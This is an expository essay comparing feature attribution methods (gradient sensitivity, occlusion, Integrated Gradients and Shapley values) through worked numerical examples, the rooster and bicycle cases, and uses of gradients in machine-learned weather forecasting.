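# Explaining a change in a model's output and explaining the output itself

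## Two questions about one prediction

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Each method takes one input, such as a photograph, and gives each part of it a number meant to express how much that part mattered to the output. Engineers use these numbers to check whether an image classifier relies on the object or the background, and scientists use them to look for patterns that a model has picked up from data. There are dozens of these methods, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that two of them often disagree about the same prediction. Some of that disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

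Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a neural network that detects cars in images. One way to explain its output is sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel. They write that this method answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and not the more basic question "what makes this image a car?"

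The two questions share nearly all their words, so the difference is easy to miss. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly classifies an image as "rooster" when the bird stands partly behind some yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels to reveal the hidden parts of the bird would probably raise the network's output for "rooster", so the flowers matter to the question of what would make the image more of a rooster. But yellow flowers are not evidence that a rooster is present, so the red comb and the wattle are a better answer to the question of why the network recognised one.

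### Model, score, gradient, heatmap, baseline

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers, x, and returns one number, the score f(x). The entries in the list are the features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text encoded as numbers, or an applicant's income and age. A network that sorts images into a thousand classes produces a thousand scores, so anyone explaining its output has to pick one, usually the score for the predicted class. A final step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Most explanation methods work on the score just before that step, the logit, which one can think of as the amount of evidence for a class.

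The gradient of a model at x is a list of slopes, one for each feature. A slope is the rate at which the score changes when one feature moves a little and all the others stay put. If the slope is 3, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. When several features move a little at once, the effects add up:

f(x + ε) − f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the change in feature i, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope, or partial derivative, for that feature. Backpropagation, which engineers also use to train networks, computes all the slopes in one backward pass. The sensitivity of the score to a feature is this slope, though many researchers square it or take its absolute value. Either step removes the sign, so the result no longer shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the score.

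For images, researchers usually display the result as a heatmap, a picture the same size as the input in which each pixel's colour shows its explanation score. A map of slopes and a map of contributions both appear as coloured patches over the photograph, so readers can't tell from the heatmap alone which calculation produced it.

The last term is the baseline, a second input x′ to compare with x. It represents the features being absent or ordinary. Common choices are an all-zero input (such as a black image), the average of the data, and a blurred copy of the photograph. According to Sarpong and Commey, every attribution method whose scores add up to a total needs such a reference point, whether or not its users state one, and most of these methods divide up the difference f(x) − f(x′).

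### Where the distinction comes from

The car example is older than the 2017 tutorial. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) compared three ways of making heatmaps and objected to the one that uses partial derivatives. They wrote that partial derivatives, strictly speaking, do not explain "what speaks for the presence of a car in the image", but only show which change would make the image belong more, or less, to the category. They preferred layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network until every pixel has a share of it. All five had helped to invent that method. That is a reason to test the distinction on a case that does not depend on anyone's preferred method, though it is not an argument against the distinction.

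A year later, *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) used a scooter as its example instead of a car. Sensitivity analysis gave high scores to stretches of empty street, and the paper explained that motorbike-like shapes in those places would certainly raise the score for "scooter". That seems right, but it is less precise than the mathematics. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, and painting a motorbike onto an empty road or uncovering a rooster is a much larger one.

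The tutorial of 2017 gave the distinction its most quotable form and also a piece of algebra to go with it. Montavon and colleagues define the sensitivity score of a feature as its squared slope, and squared slopes add up to the squared length of the gradient:

Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² = ‖∇f(x)‖²

The right-hand side measures how steep the function is at x. It does not contain f(x), so the total can be the same whether the network's score for "car" is high or near zero. In the journal version, published online in October 2017, Montavon and colleagues drop the sentence about the car and make the same point with handwritten digits. They say that sensitivity analysis explains the "local slope" of the function and not its value.

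### A linear model in full

All these examples involve large networks, and with a large network there is always a suspicion that two explanations differ because one of them got the network wrong. A model that fits on one line removes the suspicion. Take two features, a and b, and the score

f = 2 + 3a + 0.5b

at the input a = 0.1, b = 8. Then f = 2 + 0.3 + 4 = 6.3. There is a little of a and a lot of b.

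The sensitivities are the two weights, 3 and 0.5. An increase in a raises the score six times as much as the same increase in b. Squaring the slopes widens the gap to 9 against 0.25, and about 97% of the total then comes from a. These figures are the same for every input, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere.

Calculating each feature's contribution requires a baseline. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) gives the natural rule for a linear model, which is to multiply each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, wᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the baseline is a = 0 and b = 0, the baseline score is 2, which leaves a difference of 6.3 − 2 = 4.3 to explain. Feature a contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of this difference, and b contributes 0.5 × 8 = 4, or about 93%.

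Suppose instead that we compare the present input with one where a = 1 and b = 8. That input scores 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, so we need to explain why the present score is 2.7 lower. Feature a accounts for 3 × (0.1 − 1) = −2.7. Feature b accounts for none of the difference because it has the same value in both inputs.

| Question about the score of 6.3 | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast would it change? | 3 | 0.5 | not a share of anything |
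| Why 6.3 and not 2 (a = 0, b = 0)? | 0.3 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Why 6.3 and not 9 (a = 1, b = 8)? | −2.7 | 0 | −2.7 |

Depending on the row, the most important feature is a, b, or a with the sign reversed. All the rows are correct because each answers a different question. The model is already fully known, so studying it further could not show that one row is the real answer. The slope of a is positive because raising a would raise the score. Its contribution is −2.7 because the value of a is low, which is why the score falls short of 9. Someone who reduced a because of the −2.7 would lower the score further.

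*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a financial example of this. Its model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar adds almost ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. But a person who has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first. The ranking flips even though the model is linear, which is hard to reconcile with Ancona and colleagues' remark that the two kinds of attribution converge for linear models. A linear model does guarantee that methods that multiply slopes by inputs agree with each other, provided they share a baseline.

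A feature's attribution and its gradient can have opposite signs even when the baseline is zero. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) gives the example f = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), where the score is 2 and the gradient is (1, −1). Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the slopes on the way from the baseline to the input, gives each feature a contribution of +1. The second feature's contribution is positive because its weight and value are both negative. If a climate scientist took (1, 1) as a direction in which to push the system, both features would go up by the same amount, the effects would cancel, and the score would stay at 2. Hui and colleagues consider this a weakness of the usual definition of attribution, and they propose another one for scientists who want to influence an outcome. One could equally say that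 the usual definition serves its own purpose (they grant that it succeeds feature by feature) and that a scientist who wants to push the system should look at slopes.

Statisticians faced a similar choice in ordinary regression long before there were heatmaps for neural networks. Ulrike Grömping's article on the relative importance of variables mentions "level importance", a measure Achen advocated in 1982, which multiplies a variable's mean by its regression coefficient. This equals the variable's contribution for an average input, measured from a baseline of zero.

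### The constant that belongs to nobody

The 2 at the front of the formula does not appear in any column for a or b because it does not depend on the features. The contributions measured from the zero baseline add up to 4.3 rather than 6.3 because they leave out the baseline's score of 2.

One can make it disappear by choosing a root point as the reference, as Letzgus and colleagues describe. A root point is an input at which the score is exactly zero, so the difference f(x) − f(x′) is simply f(x), and the contributions add up to the entire score. The split between the features still depends on which root point is chosen, even though the features now seem to explain everything. This model has infinitely many root points, one for every solution of 2 + 3a + 0.5b = 0. At the root point a = 0, b = −4, the contributions are 0.3 for a and 6 for b. The root point closest to the actual input lies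 near a = −1.94, b = 7.66, and from there a gets 6.13 and b gets 0.17. Both pairs add up to 6.3, but b has 95% of the score in the first, while a has 97% in the second, the same share it had of the squared slopes.

Adding up to the full score is therefore a weaker achievement than it sounds, because the constant has been included in the feature scores, and the choice of root point determined which features it went to. Letzgus and colleagues sensibly conclude that the reference value is part of the user's question. In their example, an item is currently valued at 1,200 dollars, and one can work on the question of why it is valued at 1,200 rather than the usual 1,000.

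### A rate, a difference or a value

Someone might want to explain three things about a prediction. The first is a rate of change, or how quickly the score would move if a feature did. Saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the gradient, show this. The second is the difference between this score and the score of some baseline. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values (a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain) both divide up this difference. The third is the value itself, here 6.3, which layer-wise relevance propagation was designed to explain.

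The value may not be a separate thing to explain, because the people who drew the distinction kept describing explanations of it as comparisons. Samek and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their method explains a prediction relative to the neutral state f(x) = 0, and in 2016 that decomposition explains why the function reached a certain value "and not zero". On that wording, the question "what makes this image a car?" includes an unstated comparison with zero.

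The field uses the words "local" and "global" inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and contributions relative to a baseline "global" ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) does the reverse, calling a linear model's weights the global attribution and the weights times the inputs the local one. Elsewhere, "local" means that an explanation concerns a single input. It is safer to name the quantity than to use either word.

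People who use these methods rarely say whether they want a rate, a difference or a value explained. They ask something like "what makes this prediction more likely?" That might mean what would raise the score from its current value, what makes it higher than another input's score, or what it consists of. For the model above, the answer could be a, which has a slope of 3, or b, which contributes 4 of the 4.3 points above the zero baseline. The problem is to work out which of the three explanations the person wants, and whether explaining a value is really distinct from explaining a difference.

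## What a small change would do to the score

Scientists used slopes to explain their models before anyone applied them to image networks. Montavon and colleagues list medical diagnosis, ecology and predicting which chemicals cause mutations among the uses. Researchers report the slopes in three forms, two of which drop the sign, which a user may need.

### Signed, absolute and squared slopes

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the model

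f = 1 + 3 · income − 4 · debt

where both features are in units of $10,000. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2 scores 1 + 15 − 8 = 8. The signed slopes are 3 and −4, so more income would raise the score and more debt would lower it.

| Form of the sensitivity score | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed slope | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Absolute slope | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Squared slope | 9 | 16 | 25 |

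Each sum has a meaning, though none equals the applicant's score of 8. The −1 is the rate at which the score changes if income and debt rise together by equal amounts. The 7 is the fastest rate at which the score can rise if both features change by equal amounts, each in whichever direction raises the score. For example, raising income by 0.1 and cutting debt by 0.1 adds 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 points.

The 25 is the squared length of the gradient, which is 5. To see what the squared slopes divide up, limit the length of the combined step to 0.1, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the two changes. The best step of that length raises income by 0.06 and cuts debt by 0.08. It adds 0.18 points through income and 0.32 through debt, or 36% and 64% of the gain, and those are also the shares of 9 and 16 in 25. The same holds for any smooth model. If sᵢ is the slope of feature i, the steepest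 step of a small length ε gains about

Σᵢ ε · sᵢ² / ‖∇f‖ = ε · ‖∇f‖

and feature i supplies the share sᵢ² / ‖∇f‖² of it. So squared sensitivity scores do decompose something real, namely the gain from the most effective small step. This is the "variation" that Montavon and colleagues contrast with the value f(x).

Multiplying the bank's formula by −1 turns a score for creditworthiness into a score for risk. The signed slopes correctly switch signs, because paying off debt now lowers the score. The absolute and squared slopes don't change, so a heatmap drawn from either would look identical for the two models, even though a small change that raises one model's score lowers the other's.

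Samek and colleagues explained a network's decision that a newsgroup post was about medicine. Their sensitivity scores picked out sensible words such as "sickness" and "body", but could not separate words that support the medical label from words that count against it, such as "astronaut". They treat this as a defect of sensitivity analysis, but it comes from their use of absolute slopes, which discard the sign. Keeping the signs would not be enough to fix the problem for words, because a word enters the network as a list of numbers, each with its own slope. These slopes can be combined into a single sign only for a particular change, such as deleting the word.

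### The argument for using the gradient as an explanation

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trace gradient saliency, the usual name for this method, to two papers. Baehrens and colleagues published *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* in 2010. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman followed in 2013 with *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, whose subtitle promises visualisations of image classifiers and "saliency maps". As the titles indicate, one group wanted to explain single decisions and the other wanted to make image networks visible. Neither title mentions the effect of a small change, although that is what a gradient measures. Getting from the measurement to the aim takes an argument, which one can put like this:

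1. To ask what makes a class more likely is to ask which changes to the input would raise its score.
2. The signed gradient gives the direction and the rate of the effect of every small change.
3. So the signed gradient answers the question.

This is a decent argument, and critics of saliency maps tend to dismiss it too quickly. Someone who asks what would make a loan approval more likely is asking about changes, and needs the slopes of 3 and −4. But the opening claim isn't true of everyone who uses the words. A person who asks what makes a photograph likely to be a car may be asking about the wheels already in it, and for that person the argument fails at its first step.

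Even people who do mean changes are asking about changes of any size, whereas the gradient covers only small ones. Hardly anyone wants to know the effect of making one pixel 1% brighter.

**Large changes.** The gradient's prediction comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Chrust, in *TL & AD Models for 4D-Var*, a training lecture for weather forecasters, writes out the leftover error, which grows with the square of the change. Take a score that depends on the brightness x of one patch as 10x − x². At x = 4 the score is 24 and the slope there is 2, but it changes as x does. Raising x by 0.1 adds 0.19 to the score, close to the predicted 0.2. Raising it by 1 adds 1 instead of the predicted 2, and raising it by 4 lowers the score by 8 instead of raising it by 8.

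Taking a small step, measuring the slopes again and repeating solves the problem of size and raises the score, but it leads away from anything a camera would record. Montavon and colleagues describe following the gradient all the way to an input that a network rates as highly as possible for some class, with a mild penalty on extreme pixel values. The result is typically a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. In their test with handwritten digits, the network classified such images with full certainty, although they did not look like real digits.

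The effects of small changes to many features add up, so the signed slopes are enough to calculate the total change in the score. If the loan applicant earns 0.1 more and borrows 0.1 more, the score changes by 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Absolute slopes are not enough, because they don't show which changes raise the score and which lower it.

A heatmap does hide the joint character of the answer, however, since it shows the slopes one pixel at a time. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, look for whole patterns of change instead. They ask which small change to a scan, spread over all its pixels, would alter the classifier's predicted probabilities the most. With two classes there turns out to be only one such pattern. If s is the difference between the two logits and p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, a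 small change δ shifts the prediction by an amount proportional to

p₁ · p₂ · (∇s · δ)²

so any small change that does not overlap with the gradient pattern ∇s has no effect at this level of approximation. The square means that adding the pattern and subtracting it count as equally large shifts, so the direction is missing here too. Sengupta and Anastasio call their reading "strictly local". For larger changes, they warn, the classifier's confidence also depends on the sign of the change, on how close the case is to the boundary between the classes, and on curvature that the formula leaves out. They also tell readers not to treat the sensitive part of a scan as an outline of the relevant anatomy.

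A feature's slope depends on the units it is recorded in. If the bank records debt in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, the slope for debt drops from −4 to −0.4. Income's share of the squared slopes then jumps from 36% to 98%, though neither the applicant nor the bank's decisions have changed. This matters little for the pixels of a photograph, which all use the same scale. But in a table that mixes income, age and the number of late payments, a ranking by slope means almost nothing until someone decides which changes are comparable. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its typical spread in the data. Where possible, it is better to give the effect of a specific change, because paying back $5,000 raises the score by 2 points whichever units the bank uses.

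**Unrealistic changes.** In practice, it may not be possible for one feature to change while all the others stay fixed. Suppose that customers whose income rises by $10,000 usually take on $10,000 of extra debt, perhaps through a bigger mortgage. The slope for income is still 3, but a realistic rise in income lowers the score by 1. Higgs and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the earth sciences, where temperature, wind and pressure depend on each other and nobody can change one alone. They suggest changing physically related variables as a group. The gradient is still defensible here because the signed slopes are enough to compute the effect of a small realistic change, but information about which changes are realistic has to come from elsewhere.

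Adversarial perturbations are tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input that alter a classifier's output but are invisible to a person. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixel values, and the score's slope with respect to each is either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds only about 0.0001 per value, but about 10 points in total if the slopes hold over that range.

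The gradient's answer is correct in such a case, because the perturbation does raise the score. An engineer testing a network's resistance to attack needs to know this. The answer doesn't help someone who wants to learn which visible features would make a picture more car-like. That person needs to restrict the allowed changes but can keep the same derivative.

The argument therefore holds for a narrower question than the one it starts from. The signed gradient shows which changes in a given set raise the score, and how fast, if the changes are small, realistic and measured in comparable units. Absolute and squared slopes show only where the score is responsive.

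### The rooster behind the flowers

In the most vivid criticism of sensitivity analysis, Samek and colleagues expect much more of the gradient than this. They expect a sensitivity heatmap of the half-hidden rooster to mark the yellow flowers in front of it, but they reason from what is visible in the picture and do not report the gradient values at the flower pixels.

Would the slopes be large there? Restoring the bird is a coordinated change as well as a large one, because every petal pixel has to move to its own particular colour. A small example shows how little the slopes reveal about it. Let two patches of the picture be covered by flowers, and let h₁ and h₂ measure how far each patch has changed from flowers (0) to feathers (1). Here are three possible networks:

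| Score for "rooster" | With the flowers | Slope for each patch | With the bird uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2.5h₁ + 2.5h₂ | 3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 3 + 5h₁h₂ | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 − h₁ − h₂ + 7h₁h₂ | 3 | −1 | 8 |

All three networks give the original picture 3 points and the uncovered bird 8. In the top row, the slopes predict this gain correctly. The middle network responds only when both patches show feathers, so its slopes are zero and a heatmap would leave the flowers blank. In the bottom row, the score falls when the bird is uncovered a little but rises by 5 when it is fully uncovered. An absolute or squared heatmap of that network would mark the flowers, apparently as Samek and colleagues expect, even though the slopes wrongly predict that uncovering the bird would lower the score.

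Inferring that the flower pixels have high sensitivity because uncovering the rooster would raise the score is therefore a guess about the network, and so is the reverse inference from bright flowers in a sensitivity map. The direct way to find out whether uncovering the rooster would raise the score is to paint in the feathers and run the network again.

Sensitivity maps still do not list the evidence for an output. A firmer example for their critics is a photograph of a volcano, for which Samek and colleagues did compute the map. The map has high values in stretches of plain sky, and they point out that sky does not indicate a volcano. Those pixels might matter because more mountain could go there, but the score's slopes support that explanation no better than the one about the feathers. The map does establish that small changes to those patches of sky would change the score, but this is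 irrelevant to someone checking whether the network recognises the mountain.

### Weather forecasts and the value of knowing the slope

Some users mainly want to know how small changes in a model's input would affect its output. A weather forecast, for example, starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the initial conditions, and this estimate always contains errors. In *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) ask where changes in the initial conditions most strongly affect forecasts of high-impact weather. The answer can help decide where to take extra measurements. Dividing the predicted wind speed into contributions from each region would not help much with that decision. A region might contribute a lot to the predicted wind speed, but a measuring flight there would be a waste if small errors in that region made no difference to the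 forecast.

Meteorologists were computing such slopes before neural networks entered forecasting. They choose one number from the forecast, for example the kinetic energy of the wind over a certain area three days ahead, and want its slope with respect to every temperature, wind and humidity value at the start. Changing the values one by one would take a separate forecast for each. An adjoint model does it in a single pass, backwards in time. If M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ are the tables of slopes for the successive time steps of the forecast and J is the chosen number, the calculation is

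∇J(x₀) = M₁ᵀ M₂ᵀ … Mₙᵀ ∇J(xₙ)

The calculation starts on the right, with the slopes of J at the end of the forecast, and works back to the initial conditions x₀ by multiplication. The raised T means the transpose, which swaps the inputs and outputs of each table. In *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (1997), Errico calls sensitivity analysis the principal application of adjoint models and treats their other applications as derived from it.

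The drawback of an adjoint is that coding one by hand for a conventional weather model is tedious and expensive, according to Vonich and Hakim (2024) in *Atmospheric Predictability from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*. The programmer must also decide how to treat processes that switch on and off. For a neural network, software does the same calculation automatically. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, point out that the backward pass in machine learning is equivalent to the adjoint model. The gradient used to make the doubtful heatmap of a rooster is therefore the same mathematical object as a standard forecasting tool. The paper uses the backward pass to see how GraphDOP, a network that learns to forecast directly from observations, relates measurements of different physical quantities.

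Because this tool has a physical counterpart, researchers can check it in ways they can't check pictures of roosters. They can test whether the gradient correctly describes the model and whether the model responds as the atmosphere would. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) makes the first check. It introduces a way to extract gradients from a type of generative climate model and compares them with finite differences, which means changing an input slightly, rerunning the model and seeing whether the output changes as the gradient predicts.

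In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) computed gradients of a target quantity with respect to the initial weather for the storm Xynthia. Higgs and colleagues, who review the study, say that the target was kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay and that the study compared a neural network with the adjoint of a physics-based model. Both showed the greatest sensitivity in the same narrow band of moisture, part of an atmospheric river that fed the storm. The network's pattern was smoother but otherwise similar for water vapour, temperature and north–south wind. This is good evidence that the network had learned something about how such storms grow, though it comes from one storm.

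Other models have done worse. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) examined whether two machine-learned models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM, were fit for data assimilation, the process of combining observations with a forecast to estimate the current weather. In 2026 Tian, Holdaway and Kleist published a comparison with a conventional model, which Higgs and colleagues summarise. GraphCast showed a spurious sensitivity at the location of the disturbance, lacked the expected sensitivity upstream of it, and overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten. NeuralGCM, which combines learned parts with a physical core, had noise across its vertical levels. The gradients of both learned models were numerically exact, so they accurately reflected unphysical behaviour in the models. That is useful to someone debugging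 GraphCast, but a forecaster who relied on its gradients to decide where to send an aircraft might send it to the wrong place.

Accurate forecasts don't guarantee accurate slopes either. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion around two lobes. Its forecasts were nearly perfect (an R² of 0.9999 on held-out data). Since they knew the equations, they could compute the true slopes. The network's slopes were closest to these in the unstable region between the lobes, where its forecasts were worst, and less close inside the lobes, where its forecasts were best. They attribute this to errors growing slowly inside a lobe, which lets a network predict well there even with the wrong slopes.

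### Following the gradient through a weather model

These slopes can also be used to change the initial conditions and see how much better the forecast gets. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, did this with GraphCast for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. They ran a forecast, measured its error against a reconstruction of the weather that followed, computed the slope of the error with respect to every initial value, and moved all the values a little in the direction that reduced it. A slope is reliable only for small changes, so they repeated these steps many times, beginning with two-day forecasts and gradually lengthening them.

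At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than the originals. The smallest improvement was 77%, and in a subset optimised over longer periods, some skill remained beyond 30 days. The method needs to know the later weather in advance, so it does not yet help with real forecasts. The results do show that starting conditions exist from which GraphCast would have got these forecasts nearly right.

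It is much less clear whether those starting conditions are closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim fed them into another network, Pangu-Weather. At four days, the new starting conditions cut the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. An earlier test on a single heatwave had shown similar gains in both models at ten days, which suggested that GraphCast's own faults were not critical to the gains, but the larger sample changed that conclusion. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times that GraphCast uses and has no input for vertical air motion. But Vonich and Hakim conclude that the changes correct both errors in the estimated weather and errors peculiar to GraphCast.

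They also consider whether their procedure amounts to an adversarial attack. One of their replies is that an attack tries to increase a network's error, while they reduce it. This is not very reassuring, because an attacker who wants a network to label an image "ostrich" also reduces an error, the distance between the network's output and that label. Their other evidence is stronger, because random-looking pixel noise would not be expected to produce it. Averaged over all the starting times, the changes form large, physically coherent patterns, chiefly a strengthening of the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Independent studies have found signs that the reconstruction makes this circulation too weak.

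A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), tried to separate errors in the initial weather from errors in the model. Vonich and Hakim first adjusted only GraphCast's weights, which improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the initial weather had. A better forecast therefore doesn't show whether the error came from the input or the model. Next they adjusted both together, accepting a change to the initial weather only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second model, Pangu-Weather. Otherwise, they allowed only a change to GraphCast's weights. The gap between the two models' average error reductions fell from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast, with both sets of corrections, forecast about as well as before.

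That is a sensible way to exclude changes that only exploit GraphCast's quirks. But part of the narrowing comes from the design, because Pangu-Weather was used in selecting the changes on which it was then compared. A model not used in the selection would provide a harder test.

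## What a feature adds relative to a baseline

Slopes describe what happens close to the present input. To find out how much a wheel contributes to a network's score for "car", an engineer can make a larger change by covering the wheel with a grey patch and running the network again. Researchers call this occlusion. The occlusion score of feature i is

f(x) − f(x with feature i set to x′ᵢ)

where x′ᵢ is the feature's value in the baseline, here the grey of the patch. If the photograph scores 9 and the photograph with the covered wheel scores 7, the wheel gets 2.

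Letzgus and colleagues call removal perhaps the most straightforward way to test a feature's contribution, and it works on any model that one can run twice. The result is the difference between the two scores, so it depends on what replaces the feature as well as on the feature itself. For example, covering a wheel with a black patch might lower the score only from 9 to 8, because the patch looks a bit like a tyre, and the wheel's measured contribution would then be 1.

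In a linear model, occlusion scores equal the contributions calculated in the first section, so they add up to f(x) − f(x′). The scores may not add up to this difference in a nonlinear model where one feature can substitute for another.

### When one wheel is enough

Suppose a model scores pictures for "bicycle". Its two features, a and b, measure how clearly the front and rear wheels are visible, and the score is

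f = min(1, a + b)

One clearly visible wheel is enough for the full score of 1. In our picture both wheels are visible, so a = 1, b = 1 and f = min(1, 2) = 1. The baseline is a picture with no wheels, so a = 0, b = 0 and f = 0.

Both slopes are 0, because the score stays at 1 until the sum of a and b drops below 1. Occlusion also gives 0 for each wheel, since f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 0) = 1. But removing both wheels lowers the score from 1 to 0. The model has no other features, so the wheels must account for the entire difference, even though both methods give each wheel 0.

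The zeros are correct answers to narrower questions. The slopes show that making a wheel slightly clearer or fainter would not affect the score. Occlusion shows that the model would still recognise the bicycle if a lamppost hid one wheel, which an engineer concerned about such obstructions needs to know. Explaining why this picture scores 1 when an empty one scores 0 requires a different calculation.

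This flattening of the score is known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-feature example to argue against gradients. Their function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although the score is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. They conclude that gradients break a rule every attribution method should obey, namely that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. But the rule already assumes a baseline. It is a fair requirement for a method meant to explain a difference, and the gradient fails it only when used for that purpose.

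Real networks saturate too. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, tracked the output of an image classifier, Inception V4, along a series of images leading from a baseline to a photograph. The output for the correct class rose at first, then quickly flattened, and was hardly changing by the time the images reached the photograph.

### Integrated Gradients

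If the slopes at the end of the journey are uninformative, one can collect them along the way. This is the idea behind Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced. The user picks a baseline and generates a series of inputs that lie on a straight line between it and the actual input. With a black baseline, these are copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to normal. The program computes the slopes for each copy, averages them for each feature, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

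IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the integral is the average slope over that range.

For the bicycle, the line consists of the points (α, α), where the score is min(1, 2α). The slope for each wheel is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Each feature changes by 1, so each wheel gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the two shares add up to the score difference of 1.

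The attributions always add up to the total change in the score, f(x) − f(x′), because the slopes account for the change over each tiny step from x′ to x. This property is called completeness. Comparing the sum with f(x) − f(x′) also checks the computation, which is approximate because a computer can use only a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually brought the sum to within 5% of the true difference, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

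Routes other than a straight line from the baseline to the input give attributions that are just as complete but divide the difference in other proportions. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with a theorem that it is the only route that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' uniqueness claims, and they offer sets of axioms that do single the method out. But axioms like completeness and linearity govern how to divide the difference between two inputs, not which input to use as the baseline.

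### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the change in a model's score among the features, as if the features were players splitting a joint gain. The features start at their baseline values and switch to their actual values one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the score when it switches. This credit depends on the order of switching, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

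Two wheels can be switched in two orders. In each order, the wheel switched first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each wheel's contribution averages 0.5 over the two orders.

The general formula groups together the orders that have the same features ahead of feature i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features that have already switched, |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the number of features in the model. The value v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In any one order, the credits add up to f(x) − f(x′) because they cover every step from f(x′) to f(x). The features' average credits over all orders therefore add up to the same total.

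Computing this exactly requires running the model once for every set of features. Twenty features form more than a million sets, and Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 or 20 features. For models with more features, programs usually sample some of the orders or use shortcuts specific to the type of model.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same result for the bicycle, but they can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to min(a, b), the smaller of two features, at a = 1 and b = 3, with a baseline of zero.

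| Values for a and b | min(1, a + b) at (1, 1) | min(a, b) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Difference f(x) − f(x′) | 1 | 1 |

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), a is always the smaller feature and limits the score, so Integrated Gradients attributes the full difference of 1 to a. Shapley values instead switch each feature to its final value in a single step. The score rises by 1 only when the second feature is switched, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other, which seems right. The difference of 1 is a fact about the model, but how it is divided depends on whether one imagines the features growing together or being switched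 one at a time. Occlusion gives each feature the full 1, because removing either would lower the score to 0. That is also correct, though the two attributions then add up to twice the difference.

### The score that the baseline already had

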